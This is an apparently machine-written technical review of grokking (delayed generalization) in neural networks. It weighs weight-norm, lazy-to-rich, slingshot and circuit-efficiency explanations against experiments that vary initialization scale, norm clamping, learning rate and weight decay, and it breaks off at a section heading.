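# Testing explanations of grokking by changing weight norm, initialization scale and weight decay

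## Grokking, four explanations of it, and what each predicts

Grokking is delayed generalization in a neural network. The network first fits its training data almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on held-out test data. Much later in training, its test accuracy rises to nearly 100%. The grokking delay is the number of training steps between fitting the training set and reaching high test accuracy. There are at least four competing explanations of grokking, and the best evidence for or against them comes from experiments that change the network or its training and measure the effect on the delay.

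Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the effect in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) to fill in the tables of operations such as division modulo 97. In their best-known run, they trained on a random half of all the division equations. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely moved for the first 100,000 and took nearly a million to match it.

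The delay depended heavily on how much data the network had. On a task about permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the table available for training, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40–50%. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy tended to rise together. Of the training variations that Power and colleagues compared, weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight toward zero, helped most. It more than halved the data needed compared with most of the others. Yet their million-step run, made to show how late generalization can begin, used no weight decay, so any explanation that requires weight decay has to account for that run.

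### Modular addition, the standard task

Most later experiments use addition modulo a prime p. The network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. The experimenter trains the network on a random fraction of the p² possible pairs and tests it on the rest. Each number enters as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4.

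The version that many others have copied comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), who set p = 113 and trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs, using the whole training set at every step. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, and test accuracy followed after about 10,000 steps. The network generalized at once when trained on 60% or more of the pairs, but with 10% or 20% it had still not generalized after 40,000 steps.

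Nanda and colleagues also worked out what the trained network computes. It places each number on a circle, representing a by cos(ω_k a) and sin(ω_k a) with ω_k = 2πk/p, for a handful of frequencies k. Its middle layers combine these by the standard trigonometric identities into the cosine and sine of ω_k(a + b), which amounts to adding two angles. The score for each candidate answer c, its logit, is then roughly a weighted sum over the frequencies of

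cos(ω_k(a + b − c)).

These waves all peak at the correct c and largely cancel at other values of c. The main network used five frequencies. Deleting any one of them from the output raised the loss sharply, and deleting everything except those five lowered it by 70%. This solution, which the literature calls the Fourier solution, grew gradually between roughly steps 1,400 and 9,400, while test accuracy stayed flat. Test accuracy jumped only as the memorized part of the solution faded.

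### The quantities that experiments change

The weight norm ‖w‖, the square root of the sum of all squared weights, measures how large the weights are overall. Experimenters can set its starting value through the initialization scale σ, which multiplies the standard random initial weights. The learning rate η sets the size of each step of the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

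Weight decay, with strength λ, comes in two forms that are easy to confuse. An L2 penalty adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, which adds λw to the gradient. Decoupled decay leaves the gradient alone and shrinks the weights in a separate operation. Under plain gradient descent the two give the same update. Under Adam they do not, as Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed. Adam keeps a running average m̂ of the gradient and a running average v̂ of its square, and divides one by the root of the other, weight by weight (ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero):

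Adam with an L2 penalty: g = ∇L(w) + λw, then w ← w − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

AdamW (decoupled): g = ∇L(w), then w ← w − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) − ηλw

In the first line, the division also scales the penalty, so weights with large gradients shrink less than they should. The problem is worse in grokking because once a network has memorized its data, the loss gradient nearly vanishes and g is close to λw. The division then cancels λ, and each weight moves toward zero by about η per step, regardless of the penalty's strength. AdamW avoids this. At the common setting η = 0.001 and λ = 1, it removes 0.1% of every weight per step, enough to halve the norm in about 700 steps if no gradient opposes the decay.

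Loshchilov and Hutter's formula leaves the base learning rate out of the decay term. The form with ηλ, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also gives, is the relevant one for interpreting the grokking experiments, because in it a higher learning rate also shrinks the weights faster.

The choice of loss function also matters. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, keeps falling as the network's logits grow, even after every training answer is right, so its gradient keeps pushing the weights toward larger values. With squared error, this push stops once the outputs match their fixed targets. Some disagreements over grokking are between groups that used different losses.

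### Four proposed causes

The weight-norm explanation attributes the delay in generalization to the time the weight norm takes to fall. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) argue in *Omnigrok* that solutions that generalize have a moderate norm, while a network with larger weights can fit the training set almost anywhere. Such a network therefore memorizes first and generalizes only when weight decay, or some other pressure, has shrunk the weights far enough.

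*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) attributes grokking to late feature learning. The network starts in the lazy regime, where it behaves like a model that is linear in its parameters and its internal features barely change. It fits the training data using its initial features. It generalizes only after training enters the rich regime and the features change to suit the task.

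Another proposed cause of grokking is an instability of adaptive optimizers such as Adam. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) observed cycles late in training that they call slingshots. In each cycle, the norm of the last layer grows fast, the training loss spikes, and the norm levels off. The features change quickly around the spike, and without explicit regularization, they saw grokking almost exclusively at the onset of slingshots.

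The last explanation is circuit efficiency. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that a network forms a memorizing circuit quickly and a generalizing circuit slowly, but that the generalizing circuit produces larger logits for the same parameter norm. Weight decay therefore gradually shifts the network from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one.

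These accounts overlap, and summaries often blend them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes grokking as a competition between circuits under weight decay and, in the next sentence, as something the initial norm can induce or eliminate. But Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, describe a literature divided between groups that report a critical norm and groups that think the norm merely accompanies grokking.

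### What each explanation predicts

The table lists what each explanation predicts under four interventions. An asterisk marks a prediction that follows from the proposed cause but that its proponents did not state.

| Explanation | Remove weight decay | Enlarge the initial weights | Hold the norm constant | Replace Adam by plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling weight norm | No generalization from a large norm, unless something else lowers it | Delay appears or grows | Almost no delay at a suitably small norm; no generalization well above it* | Nothing definite |
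| Lazy-to-rich transition | Grokking can still occur | Delay grows | Nothing definite | Grokking can still occur |
| Slingshots | Grokking occurs, together with slingshots | Nothing definite | Nothing definite | No slingshots, so no grokking unless explicit regularization is present |
| Circuit efficiency | Nothing definite | Delay can appear in tasks such as image recognition; nothing definite for modular addition | Nothing definite | Grokking persists if weight decay stays* |

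A delay in generalization without weight decay does not refute the weight-norm explanation, because Liu and colleagues allow for implicit regularization, meaning any tendency of training itself to favor smaller weights. They invoke it for a network trained without weight decay to predict a property of molecules, whose test loss dropped late. Kumar and colleagues report late generalization while the weight norm rises, which is much harder to reconcile with the explanation.

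Varma and colleagues write that their explanation "relies crucially on weight decay", and they call it incomplete because grokking also happens without weight decay. They speculate that gradient descent also has a regularizing effect that favors the generalizing circuit. If so, grokking should become slower as λ falls but still occur at λ = 0. Without that assumption, the theory doesn't explain why the network would switch circuits at λ = 0, so the cell stays open.

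Enlarging the initial weights does little to distinguish the two explanations that address it most directly, because both predict a longer delay. Liu and colleagues expect this because the norm has further to fall, and Kumar and colleagues because large weights make a network lazier. A longer delay is also compatible with the explanation from Varma and colleagues, in which large initial weights can make the generalizing circuit slow to learn on an ordinary image task, where it otherwise would not be. For modular addition, they think something other than the initial norm makes that circuit slow to learn, but they do not say what.

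Three of the four explanations make no definite prediction for a constant norm. Under the lazy-to-rich explanation, features can still change because a fixed norm leaves the direction of the weight vector free, but the delay can't be predicted without specifying how lazy the network is at that norm. Circuit efficiency suggests that the network should still generalize eventually, since the more efficient circuit produces larger logits and a lower loss at the same norm, but it doesn't predict when. Slingshots require the last layer to grow, which could still happen under a fixed total norm if the other layers shrank. Thilak and colleagues also found that networks could generalize without clear slingshots when weight decay or normalization limited the weights, so their claim does not extend to such cases.

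The explanations disagree most about plain gradient descent without weight decay. If the delay comes from slingshots, an instability of adaptive optimizers, it should disappear in this setting, whereas the lazy-to-rich explanation allows it to remain. However, Thilak and colleagues studied classifiers trained with cross-entropy, while the main examples of Kumar and colleagues use squared error. Grokking in the squared-error examples shows that slingshots are not necessary in general, but they could still cause the delay in the cross-entropy classifiers.

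### Observing, intervening, and intervening on one thing alone

Much of the early evidence about the norm is correlational. Nanda and colleagues, for example, tracked the sum of squared weights during training and saw it fall smoothly while the Fourier solution formed, then steeply as test accuracy jumped. That pattern is consistent with a falling norm causing generalization. It is equally consistent with the reverse, since weight decay can remove the memorized part once the Fourier solution works and that part is no longer needed. Weight decay could also drive both changes without either causing the other. Recording the norm in more runs would not show which explanation is right.

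An intervention partly breaks this tie, because the experimenter, not training, sets the value. If networks with a larger σ take longer to generalize, then σ affects the delay, but the norm may not. Scaling up the initial weights also makes the network's outputs larger and its training lazier. It also lowers the effective learning rate (the size of a step relative to the size of the weights), because Adam's steps don't grow with the weights. Each of these is a confound, an unintended effect of the intervention that could explain the longer delay by itself.

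To attribute the effect to one quantity, an experiment has to change only that quantity. Kumar and colleagues come closer to this by multiplying the network's output by a fixed factor, the output scale α, which changes laziness without changing the initial weights. (Liu and colleagues use α for what is called σ above.) Truong and colleagues instead control the weight norm directly with a norm clamp, which rescales the weights after every step to keep ‖w‖ at a chosen value. Their clamped and unclamped runs share the same initial weights and data split, which removes chance differences between runs.

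The clamp still changes more than the norm. In a network without normalization layers, larger weights produce larger outputs and, at a fixed learning rate, smaller relative steps. Truong and colleagues therefore limit their causal claim to settings where the norm sets the scale of the function the network computes. The clamp's effect changed when they added LayerNorm, which standardizes the size of internal signals and so loosens the link between weight size and output size. This makes output scale a serious alternative to the norm itself as the quantity that controls the delay.

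## Rescaling the initial weights: the Omnigrok experiments

Much of the experimental evidence for the weight-norm explanation comes from *Omnigrok*. Liu and colleagues enlarged the initial weights of several networks, which then grokked on tasks where they normally generalize without delay. When they instead held a transformer's weight norm at a low value, most of its grokking delay on modular addition disappeared. Other groups have since reproduced the effect of large initial weights, but it is less clear whether the norm or one of its confounds is the cause.

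### The reduced loss and the Goldilocks zone

The loss of a network depends on both the length and the direction of its weight vector. To see the effect of length alone, Liu and colleagues clamp the norm at a value r and train only the direction. The lowest training loss they find this way is the reduced training loss:

L̃_train(r) = min L_train(w), over all w with ‖w‖ = r

The reduced test loss at r is the test loss of the weights that minimize training loss at norm r. Because the minimization uses only the training data, the reduced test loss can be high even when other weights of the same norm have much lower test loss.

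The reduced training loss is L-shaped when plotted against r. It is high at small norms, where the network cannot fit the training set, then falls to nearly zero above a certain norm and stays there. In principle it cannot rise again, because adding weights that don't affect the output raises a network's norm without changing its fit. The reduced test loss is U-shaped. It is also high at small norms, but it rises again at large norms, where training finds solutions that fit the training set but fail on new data.

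Liu and colleagues call this mismatch the LU mechanism, and the range of norms at the bottom of the U the Goldilocks zone. The name comes from *The Goldilocks zone* (Fort and Scherlis, 2018), which defined the zone by the curvature of the loss. Fort and Scherlis found that the loss curves upward in unusually many directions within a range of distances from the origin that includes the usual starting points. Training restricted to a random low-dimensional sphere worked well only at those distances. Their zone is mainly about how easily a network trains, while the zone in *Omnigrok* is about how well it generalizes.

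The grokking delay follows from the two curves. Once a network with too large a norm has fitted its training data, weight decay is the main force still acting on the norm. Under AdamW, the network reaches the upper edge of the zone, ‖w‖_c, after about

ln(‖w₀‖ / ‖w‖_c) / (ηλ) steps,

where ‖w₀‖ is the initial norm. A network that starts below the edge should show no delay. One that starts above it should never generalize unless weight decay or something else lowers its norm.

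### A student network with oversized weights

Liu and colleagues first tested this on an artificial regression task. A randomly initialized "teacher" network, with layers of 5, 100, 100 and 5 units and tanh activations, labels random inputs. A "student" network with the same architecture trains on 100 of these labeled samples and is tested on another 100. The teacher's weights have the standard scale, σ = 1, while the student starts at σ = 0.5 or σ = 2 and trains for 100,000 steps with Adam. To measure accuracy, Liu and colleagues count an output as correct if its error is below 0.01.

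| Student's initial weights | λ = 0 | λ = 0.03 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | Generalizes fast | Generalizes fast | Generalizes fast |
| σ = 2 | Does not generalize | Generalizes late (grokking) | Generalizes sooner |

All six outcomes match the prediction. In a finer sweep of λ between 0.03 and 1 at σ = 2, the time to fit the training set did not change, but the time to generalize was inversely proportional to λ. The learning rate was 0.0003, so with decoupled decay the formula gives about 77,000 steps to halve the norm at λ = 0.03 and about 2,300 at λ = 1.

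The bottom of the U was near σ = 1, which is also the scale of the teacher's weights. The student may do best there only because the function it has to copy comes from weights of about that size. The experiment is good evidence that starting far above the norm of a known solution delays generalization, but weaker evidence that moderate norms are better in general.

### Inducing grokking on images, reviews and molecules

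On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a network with ordinary initial weights generalizes as it learns the training set. To delay generalization, Liu and colleagues cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the initial weights, ninefold in one series of runs. The network had three layers of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through), and it trained with AdamW on squared error. It fitted the 1,000 images quickly, but its test accuracy improved much later. The small training set contributed to the delay. With more data, the U-shaped curve of test error against weight norm became wider, so that even a network with oversized weights could have a low test error.

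One reviewer suspected that the squared-error loss was causing the delay, so Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with cross-entropy. They still found a delay, but they needed σ = 100 and a training set of only 200 images to produce it. Test accuracy rose to 30–40% early in training, well above the 10% expected from guessing, then stayed flat for a long time before reaching about 75%. The network had therefore learned something general before the late improvement, whereas in modular addition accuracy jumps from chance to near-perfect.

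Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024), in *Deep Grokking*, used nearly the same recipe (σ = 8, λ = 0.01) on networks of up to 12 layers and found that deeper networks grokked more. They also compared networks of equal depth trained on different amounts of data. The norms fell along almost the same smooth curve, although test accuracy differed considerably. They conclude that the norm is a poor indicator of generalization and that the rank of the features, roughly the number of independent directions they use, is a better one. The LU mechanism could still account for this result, since a wider U for larger datasets would let the same falling norm reach the zone earlier. But the result does mean that no single critical norm applies to a given network regardless of its data.

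The evidence from text is the weakest. Liu and colleagues trained a recurrent network to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative, using 1,000 reviews. With σ = 6 and λ = 1, the network fitted its training data within 100 steps but began to generalize only around step 1,000. Liu and colleagues describe this signal as weak. Their comparison run with standard initial weights generalized early, but it used no weight decay, so the two runs differ in both σ and λ. A run with σ = 1 and λ = 1 would have isolated the effect of the initial weights.

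The molecule experiment is a cleaner comparison because only σ differed between the runs, neither of which used weight decay. A graph network learned to predict the polarizability of small molecules from 200 training examples in the QM9 database. At σ = 3 its test loss dropped sharply at around step 10,000, while at σ = 1 there was no such delay. The theory doesn't easily explain the late drop, because without weight decay a network with oversized weights should stay at its first solution, as the student network did. Omnigrok therefore appeals to implicit regularization. That may be right, but the drop in test loss would look the same if the features had changed late for reasons unrelated to the weight norm.

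### What else larger initial weights change

A large norm does not limit what a network can represent. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) point out that many ReLU networks are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the outputs by c^L, where L is the number of layers. This leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged, so any classifier available at one norm is available at every other. The argument about adding useless weights, which explains the flat part of the L-shaped training loss curve, similarly implies that a network that generalizes at a moderate norm has an equivalent with the same test loss at a larger norm.

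The high test loss on the right side of the U must therefore come from the solutions that training happens to reach. It may also depend on how long training lasts, since a network that would generalize with more training still has a high test loss if the run ends first. Truong and colleagues later held networks at a range of norms and found that they generalized at every norm but took longer at higher ones.

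Vysogorets, Dawid and Kempe (2024), in *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization*, show how to cancel the effect of a larger initial norm completely in a homogeneous network of degree L. One network starts with weights w and a scaled copy starts with σw, and both are trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy without weight decay. Dividing the copy's logits by σ^L gives both networks the same probabilities. The copy's gradient is then σ times smaller and its weights are σ times larger, so a learning rate σ² times higher makes its steps equally large relative to its weights. The copy's weights therefore stay exactly σ times the original's throughout training, and the two networks have the same accuracy at every step.

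So a larger norm adds no delay in this setting once the logit scale and the learning rate are adjusted to compensate for it. Liu and colleagues adjusted neither. In their MNIST network at σ = 9, the initial outputs were roughly 9³, or about 730, times their usual size, and the effective learning rate was about nine times lower. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) gives the effective learning rate as η/‖w‖ for Adam and η/‖w‖² for plain gradient descent.

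Larger outputs also make training lazier. When the outputs are very sensitive to the weights, a tiny relative change in the weights is enough to fit the training data, so the features hardly change. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that multiplying the initial weights of a homogeneous network with q layers by σ has the same effect on laziness as multiplying its output by σ^q, provided that the initial output stays bounded. In their teacher-student experiment, four years before *Omnigrok*, the student's test error rose with the size of its initial weights and leveled off at the error of the linearized model.

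The features show the same pattern. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) tracks the effective rank of a hidden weight matrix during training. With large initial weights, the network fitted its training data after about 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set), but the rank stayed at its maximum until a grokking phase at around 10 million epochs. With small initial weights, the rank fell within the first 1,000 epochs. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), an earlier paper that shares authors with *Omnigrok*, already contains the same MNIST recipe and mentions that initialization scale regulates whether learning is lazy or rich.

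Large random outputs at the start of training can also raise test error on their own. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019) analyzed regression in the lazy regime in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*. They proved that the trained network equals the solution it would have reached from an initial output of zero, plus the part of its random initial function that fitting the training points does not remove. This remainder adds to the test error and grows with the size of the initial weights.

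Lyu and colleagues removed this problem by initializing the last layer of a two-layer ReLU network to zero, which made the network's initial output zero. They trained it on addition modulo 97 with plain gradient descent and a little weight decay. The jump in test accuracy still came later as σ rose from 1 to 100, so the delay requires neither large initial outputs nor Adam.

This still doesn't separate the effects of the norm and laziness. For smooth homogeneous networks with zero initial output, large σ and small weight decay, Lyu and colleagues proved that training stays in the lazy regime for a time of about (1/λ) · ln σ. Weight decay shrinks the weights during this time but barely changes their direction. The features begin to change only when the norm has fallen far enough. The LU mechanism gives the same logarithmic delay, apart from the unit of time, so measuring how the delay grows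 with σ can't distinguish the two explanations. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) reports a delay that grows almost linearly with σ, which neither formula predicts.

Changing the output scale can separate the effect of a large initial norm from that of lazy training. When Kumar and colleagues lowered the output scale on the MNIST task, the delay vanished, so a large initial norm is not enough to cause grokking on MNIST. Liu and colleagues did show that enlarging the initial weights alone can produce a long delay on ordinary tasks when training data are scarce, but lazy training is the better-supported explanation for that delay.

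### Holding a transformer at a smaller norm

Standard initial weights are small enough for MNIST but lead to grokking on modular addition. Liu and colleagues explain that the right weight norm depends on the network's embeddings, the vectors that represent its input symbols. The layers above have to learn on the order of p² separate cases when the embeddings are random, which takes large weights, but only on the order of p when the embeddings are well ordered. A norm that suits the random embeddings early in training is therefore too large for the ordered ones that develop later. MNIST differs because raw pixels are already a good enough representation for decent test accuracy.

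Liu and colleagues tested this on the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had trained on addition modulo 113. In a normal run, the network's weight norm rose during memorization, peaked during overfitting, and fell below its initial value by the time the network generalized. When Liu and colleagues started the network at 0.8 of its usual norm and held the norm there, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

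Because the norm was held constant, this result rules out the version of the weight-norm explanation in which generalization requires the norm to fall during training. Generalization also did not depend on weight decay shrinking the weights, since the clamp undoes any decay that shrinks all weights by the same factor. The level of the norm could still matter.

The run does not show how much the level of the norm matters, because the network started with smaller weights and the clamp also prevented the growth that normally accompanies memorization. Two further runs would separate these changes: one that starts at 0.8 of the usual norm and then trains freely, and one that stays fixed at the full initial norm. Liu and colleagues did train the transformer at many other fixed norms, from 0.1 to 4 times the usual value, and found the L-shaped and U-shaped loss curves again. But those curves show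 the losses that training reached at each norm, not how long generalization took.

Later experiments suggest that preventing the weight norm from growing may matter more than lowering it at the start. Lyle and colleagues trained a similar transformer on addition modulo 117 and periodically restored its original norm, without lowering it first. The model generalized quickly and consistently, which they attribute to the effective learning rate, since this falls when the weights grow. Truong and colleagues found that rescaling the weights just once, partway through training, had little lasting effect because the norm soon drifted back.

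The smaller norm is also confounded with logit scale, effective learning rate and laziness, any of which could have shortened the delay. Generalization does not always require a low norm. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks trained with Adam on modular addition and subtraction grokked while their norm rose continuously.

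## Varying the strength of weight decay

If generalization cannot happen until the weight norm falls, the delay should be inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay, so a tenth of the decay should give ten times the delay. Sweeps over λ have found roughly this, which is good evidence that weight decay controls the speed of grokking in those runs. They are much weaker evidence about what the decay has to change before the network generalizes, because models that work in quite different ways show the same relationship.

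### Why the delay should scale as 1/λ

Liu and colleagues' formula for the delay, ln(‖w₀‖ / ‖w‖_c) / (ηλ), assumes that only weight decay changes the weights once the network has fitted its training data. Under that assumption, AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, so after t steps the norm has fallen to about e^(−ηλt) times its starting value. With η = 0.001, halving the norm takes about 693 steps at λ = 1 and 6,931 at λ = 0.1. The starting norm matters far less than λ, because doubling it adds only the time needed for one more halving.

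In practice the weights cannot keep shrinking without spoiling the fit, at which point the loss gradient returns and opposes the decay. Liu and colleagues worked out this case for a toy addition task, describing the network by its norm and by how disordered its embeddings are. At first the norm falls freely. Once the training loss starts to rise, the network can shrink further only if its embeddings become more orderly, so it slides along the edge of the low-loss region until it generalizes. The total time is

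t = (L + h tan θ) / (ηλ),

where L is the distance to cover in log norm, h is the distance to cover in disorder, and θ is the angle of the edge. More training data makes θ smaller and the delay shorter. The delay still scales as 1/λ, but the network now spends part of it improving its embeddings. Even the weight-norm explanation, in this form, includes feature learning.

### What the sweeps found

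Liu and colleagues varied the weight decay λ for the transformer on addition modulo 113. The time to generalize was inversely proportional to λ over about two orders of magnitude. Some random seeds consistently took longer than others, but this relation held for each seed. For their MNIST network with oversized weights, it held only for λ between about 0.1 and 1. Stronger decay disrupted training. With weaker decay, the network generalized sooner than the relation predicts, so something besides explicit decay was moving it toward generalization. Liu and colleagues suggest implicit regularization.

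In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, a separate paper from the norm-clamp study, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on half of the pairs for addition modulo 97. They used AdamW with η = 0.001 and ran ten seeds at each of eight values of λ. They also recorded the squared norm when training accuracy passed 99% and again after the network had generalized. The delays in the table are derived from the norm-adjusted times in their results, and the last column applies the pure-decay formula to their measured norms.

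| λ | Runs that grokked | Mean steps to 99% test accuracy | Grokking delay (approx.) | Delay under pure decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 12,100 | 9,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 4,200 | 3,950 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 2,150 | 2,400 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 990 | 1,140 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | – | – |
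| 5 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |

Every run with λ between 0.1 and 1 grokked. Over this range, the delay between fitting the training set and grokking fell about twelvefold, close to the tenfold change that the law predicts. The total number of steps fell only sixfold because it includes the time to fit the training set, which was longer under strong decay. The paper instead attributes this to a smaller gap between the two norms under strong decay, but that can't be right, because the logarithm of their ratio rose slightly, from 1.94 to 2.28.

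The failures at λ = 0.01 and below reflect the training budget. Those runs lasted 15,000 steps, but at λ = 0.01 the norm takes about 69,000 steps to halve. They ended long before the law predicts generalization, so they don't show that grokking requires a minimum weight decay.

The failures under strong decay are different. At λ = 2, the squared norm had already fallen to about 600 by the time the network fitted its training data, and it fell no further. Truong, Truong and colleagues conclude that such strong decay prevents the network from reaching a memorizing solution with a large norm. This would explain generalization without a delay, but most of these runs never generalized, and the norm formula does not explain why.

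### How much the norm explains

The last two columns of the table agree to within about 20%, but this agreement is nearly automatic. If the norm shrinks at a known rate, its values at the start and end of any interval determine the interval's length, whatever made the network generalize at the end. The agreement confirms that decay controls the norm during the delay, but it isn't strong support for the weight-norm explanation because it doesn't show that reaching a certain norm triggers generalization.

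The formula predicts the delay less accurately when the task changes. On multiplication modulo 97, the delay was 3,320 steps, about 3.5 times the delay for addition. The paper attributes the longer delay to the larger norm of the memorizing solution, but the logarithm of the norm ratio was only about 20% larger than for addition. When the modulus for addition rose from 53 to 127, the delay fell from 2,086 steps to 585, while the formula predicted a fall from 1,679 to 1,004. The correlation across these runs was high (r = 0.91), but a larger modulus also means more training pairs, which shortens the delay on its own.

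Truong, Truong and colleagues also tried to predict the delay from the norm's path over the first 100 or so steps after fitting. Across 60 seeds at one setting, their predictions were off by 35% on average and too long in 57 cases. The delays varied by only about 19% from seed to seed, so always guessing the average delay would have been more accurate.

The learning rate results are also a problem for the decay explanation. In AdamW, η multiplies both the gradient step and the decay, so cutting it twentyfold should make grokking take about 20 times as many steps. At λ = 1, cutting η from 0.002 to 0.0001 raised the mean about 120-fold, from 840 steps to 100,350, and one of the five runs at the lowest rate never grokked. The paper counts this sweep as confirmation because a straight line in 1/η fits it with an R² of 0.92. But the extra slowdown has to come from effects that depend on the step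 size itself, such as minibatch noise or optimizer instability, which an explanation based only on decay leaves out.

### Why λ sets the speed but not the path

The 1/λ law can be derived without any target norm. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, analyzed gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, with a weak L2 penalty:

dw/dt = −∇L(w) − λw

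While the training loss is high, the first term dominates, and the network quickly reaches a solution that it would also have found without decay. A network with more weights than it needs has many such solutions, and they form a continuous surface. Once the network is on this surface, the loss gradient cancels any movement off it. What remains is the part of the decay that points along the surface:

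dw/dt = −λ P(w) w,

where P(w) is the projection onto the directions that stay on the surface. The network slides toward solutions with a smaller norm while still fitting the training data. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) likewise treats grokking as norm minimization on the zero-loss surface.

In the second equation λ is only an overall factor, so it changes how fast the network moves along its path but not the path itself. The time to any event on that path would therefore follow the 1/λ law, whether the event is the norm crossing a threshold, the features becoming useful, or a generalizing circuit displacing a memorizing one.

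The theorem covers regression with weights that stay bounded. With cross-entropy, the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so the surface of solutions lies "at infinity", as Boursier and colleagues put it. The theorem therefore does not strictly apply to transformers trained as classifiers, although the sweeps found the same scaling in them.

Lyu and colleagues also prove for classification that large initial weights and small decay make training lazy at first. After the lazy phase, the decay favors solutions with a small norm or, in classification, a large margin between the right answer and the others. If those solutions generalize, test accuracy jumps when training shifts toward them. Lyu and colleagues do not claim that grokking requires large initial weights and small decay. Without decay, training can still shift late toward larger margins or flatter regions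 of the loss, though the transition may be less sharp.

### The same law with fixed features

Grokking can occur in models that learn no features at all. Consider a linear model whose prediction is φ(x)·w, where the features φ(x) never change. With fewer training examples than weights, some directions in weight space have no effect on any training prediction. The loss gradient has no component along such a direction, so under gradient descent the weight q in that direction changes only through decay:

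q_(t+1) = (1 − ηλ) q_t

The random initial value of q affects predictions on new inputs, adding to the test error until it decays, which takes a time proportional to 1/(ηλ). The model may have fitted its training data long before then.

Levi, Beck and Bar-Sinai described grokking in linear estimators in 2024. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved the whole sequence, from overfitting to late generalization, for ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty. With small decay, the model first reaches the solution it would have found without decay. It ends near the smallest-norm solution that fits the data, which training from zero initial weights would have found directly. The delay is the time needed to remove the influence of the initial weights. The proof requires labels that the model can represent exactly. Xu and colleagues warn that with noisy labels,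 an arbitrarily small decay may prevent generalization altogether.

*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) separated the directions that don't affect the fit to the training data into those that affect predictions on new inputs and those that affect no predictions. In a synthetic model with 60 weights and 8 training examples, 8 directions determined the fit to the training data, 12 affected only predictions on new inputs, and 40 affected nothing. The weights in the last two groups decayed at the same rate, but only the 12 directions influenced the test error.

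This is a problem for the weight-norm explanation, even though decay causes the delay. Enlarging the weights in the 12 relevant directions lengthens the delay, but enlarging them in the 40 irrelevant directions could raise the norm by any amount without changing any prediction or the time to generalize. In this model, the total norm can therefore be a poor proxy for the size of the weights in the relevant directions.

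### The same law with changing features

In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) derived the 1/(ηλ) law for networks that do learn features, using squared error and an L2 penalty. After the network has classified every training example correctly, weight decay still keeps its outputs slightly short of their targets. The shortfall is proportionally largest for the parts of the target that the current features represent worst, so it leaves a gradient that can strengthen the features the network lacks.

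For modular addition, the theory of Pracher and colleagues follows one Fourier component of the task. Its main variable, Λ, is the strength of the neural tangent kernel (NTK) in that direction, which is how readily a change in the weights changes the output there. With λ scaled to match the normalization of the loss, their approximate equation is

dΛ/dt = 2λ [ay / (Λ + 2λ) − Λ],

where y is the size of the target component and a measures how strongly the shortfall feeds the growth of Λ. The first term in the brackets strengthens the feature and the second shrinks it. Since λ multiplies both, the time for Λ to reach the level needed for generalization is again roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ) when decay is weak. When decay is too strong, Λ settles below that level and the network never generalizes. This could explain the failures at λ = 2 and above, which the norm formula leaves open, although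 those runs used AdamW and a different architecture.

Pracher and colleagues tested the law on 7,560 small networks trained on addition modulo 23, one for each combination of 84 learning rates and 90 decay strengths. Generalization time was proportional to 1/(ηλ) across the region where networks grokked. A grid of 1,890 transformers gave the same scaling. Each grid used a single random seed and data split. They fitted the parameters of their curve separating memorizing from grokking networks to the observed boundary, so the curve tests how the boundary depends on η and λ but not whether the features grew by the predicted amount.

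Kim's own test on a neural network shows that a theory can predict the timing of grokking while getting at least part of the mechanism wrong. Kim trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 17 with gradient descent and heavy-ball momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. For this optimizer with an L2 penalty, the linear theory predicts a delay proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ). Among the runs in a 27-setting sweep that generalized in time, the number of steps to 90% test accuracy followed this prediction almost perfectly, with a log-log slope of 1.01 against a predicted 1. But when Kim froze the network's linearized features at step 2,000 and tracked the component that should have governed generalization, it decayed several times more slowly than the test loss. The features were changing during the delay, whereas the theory assumes they are fixed. All of these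 runs used one initialization and one data split.

### Measurements that could separate the explanations

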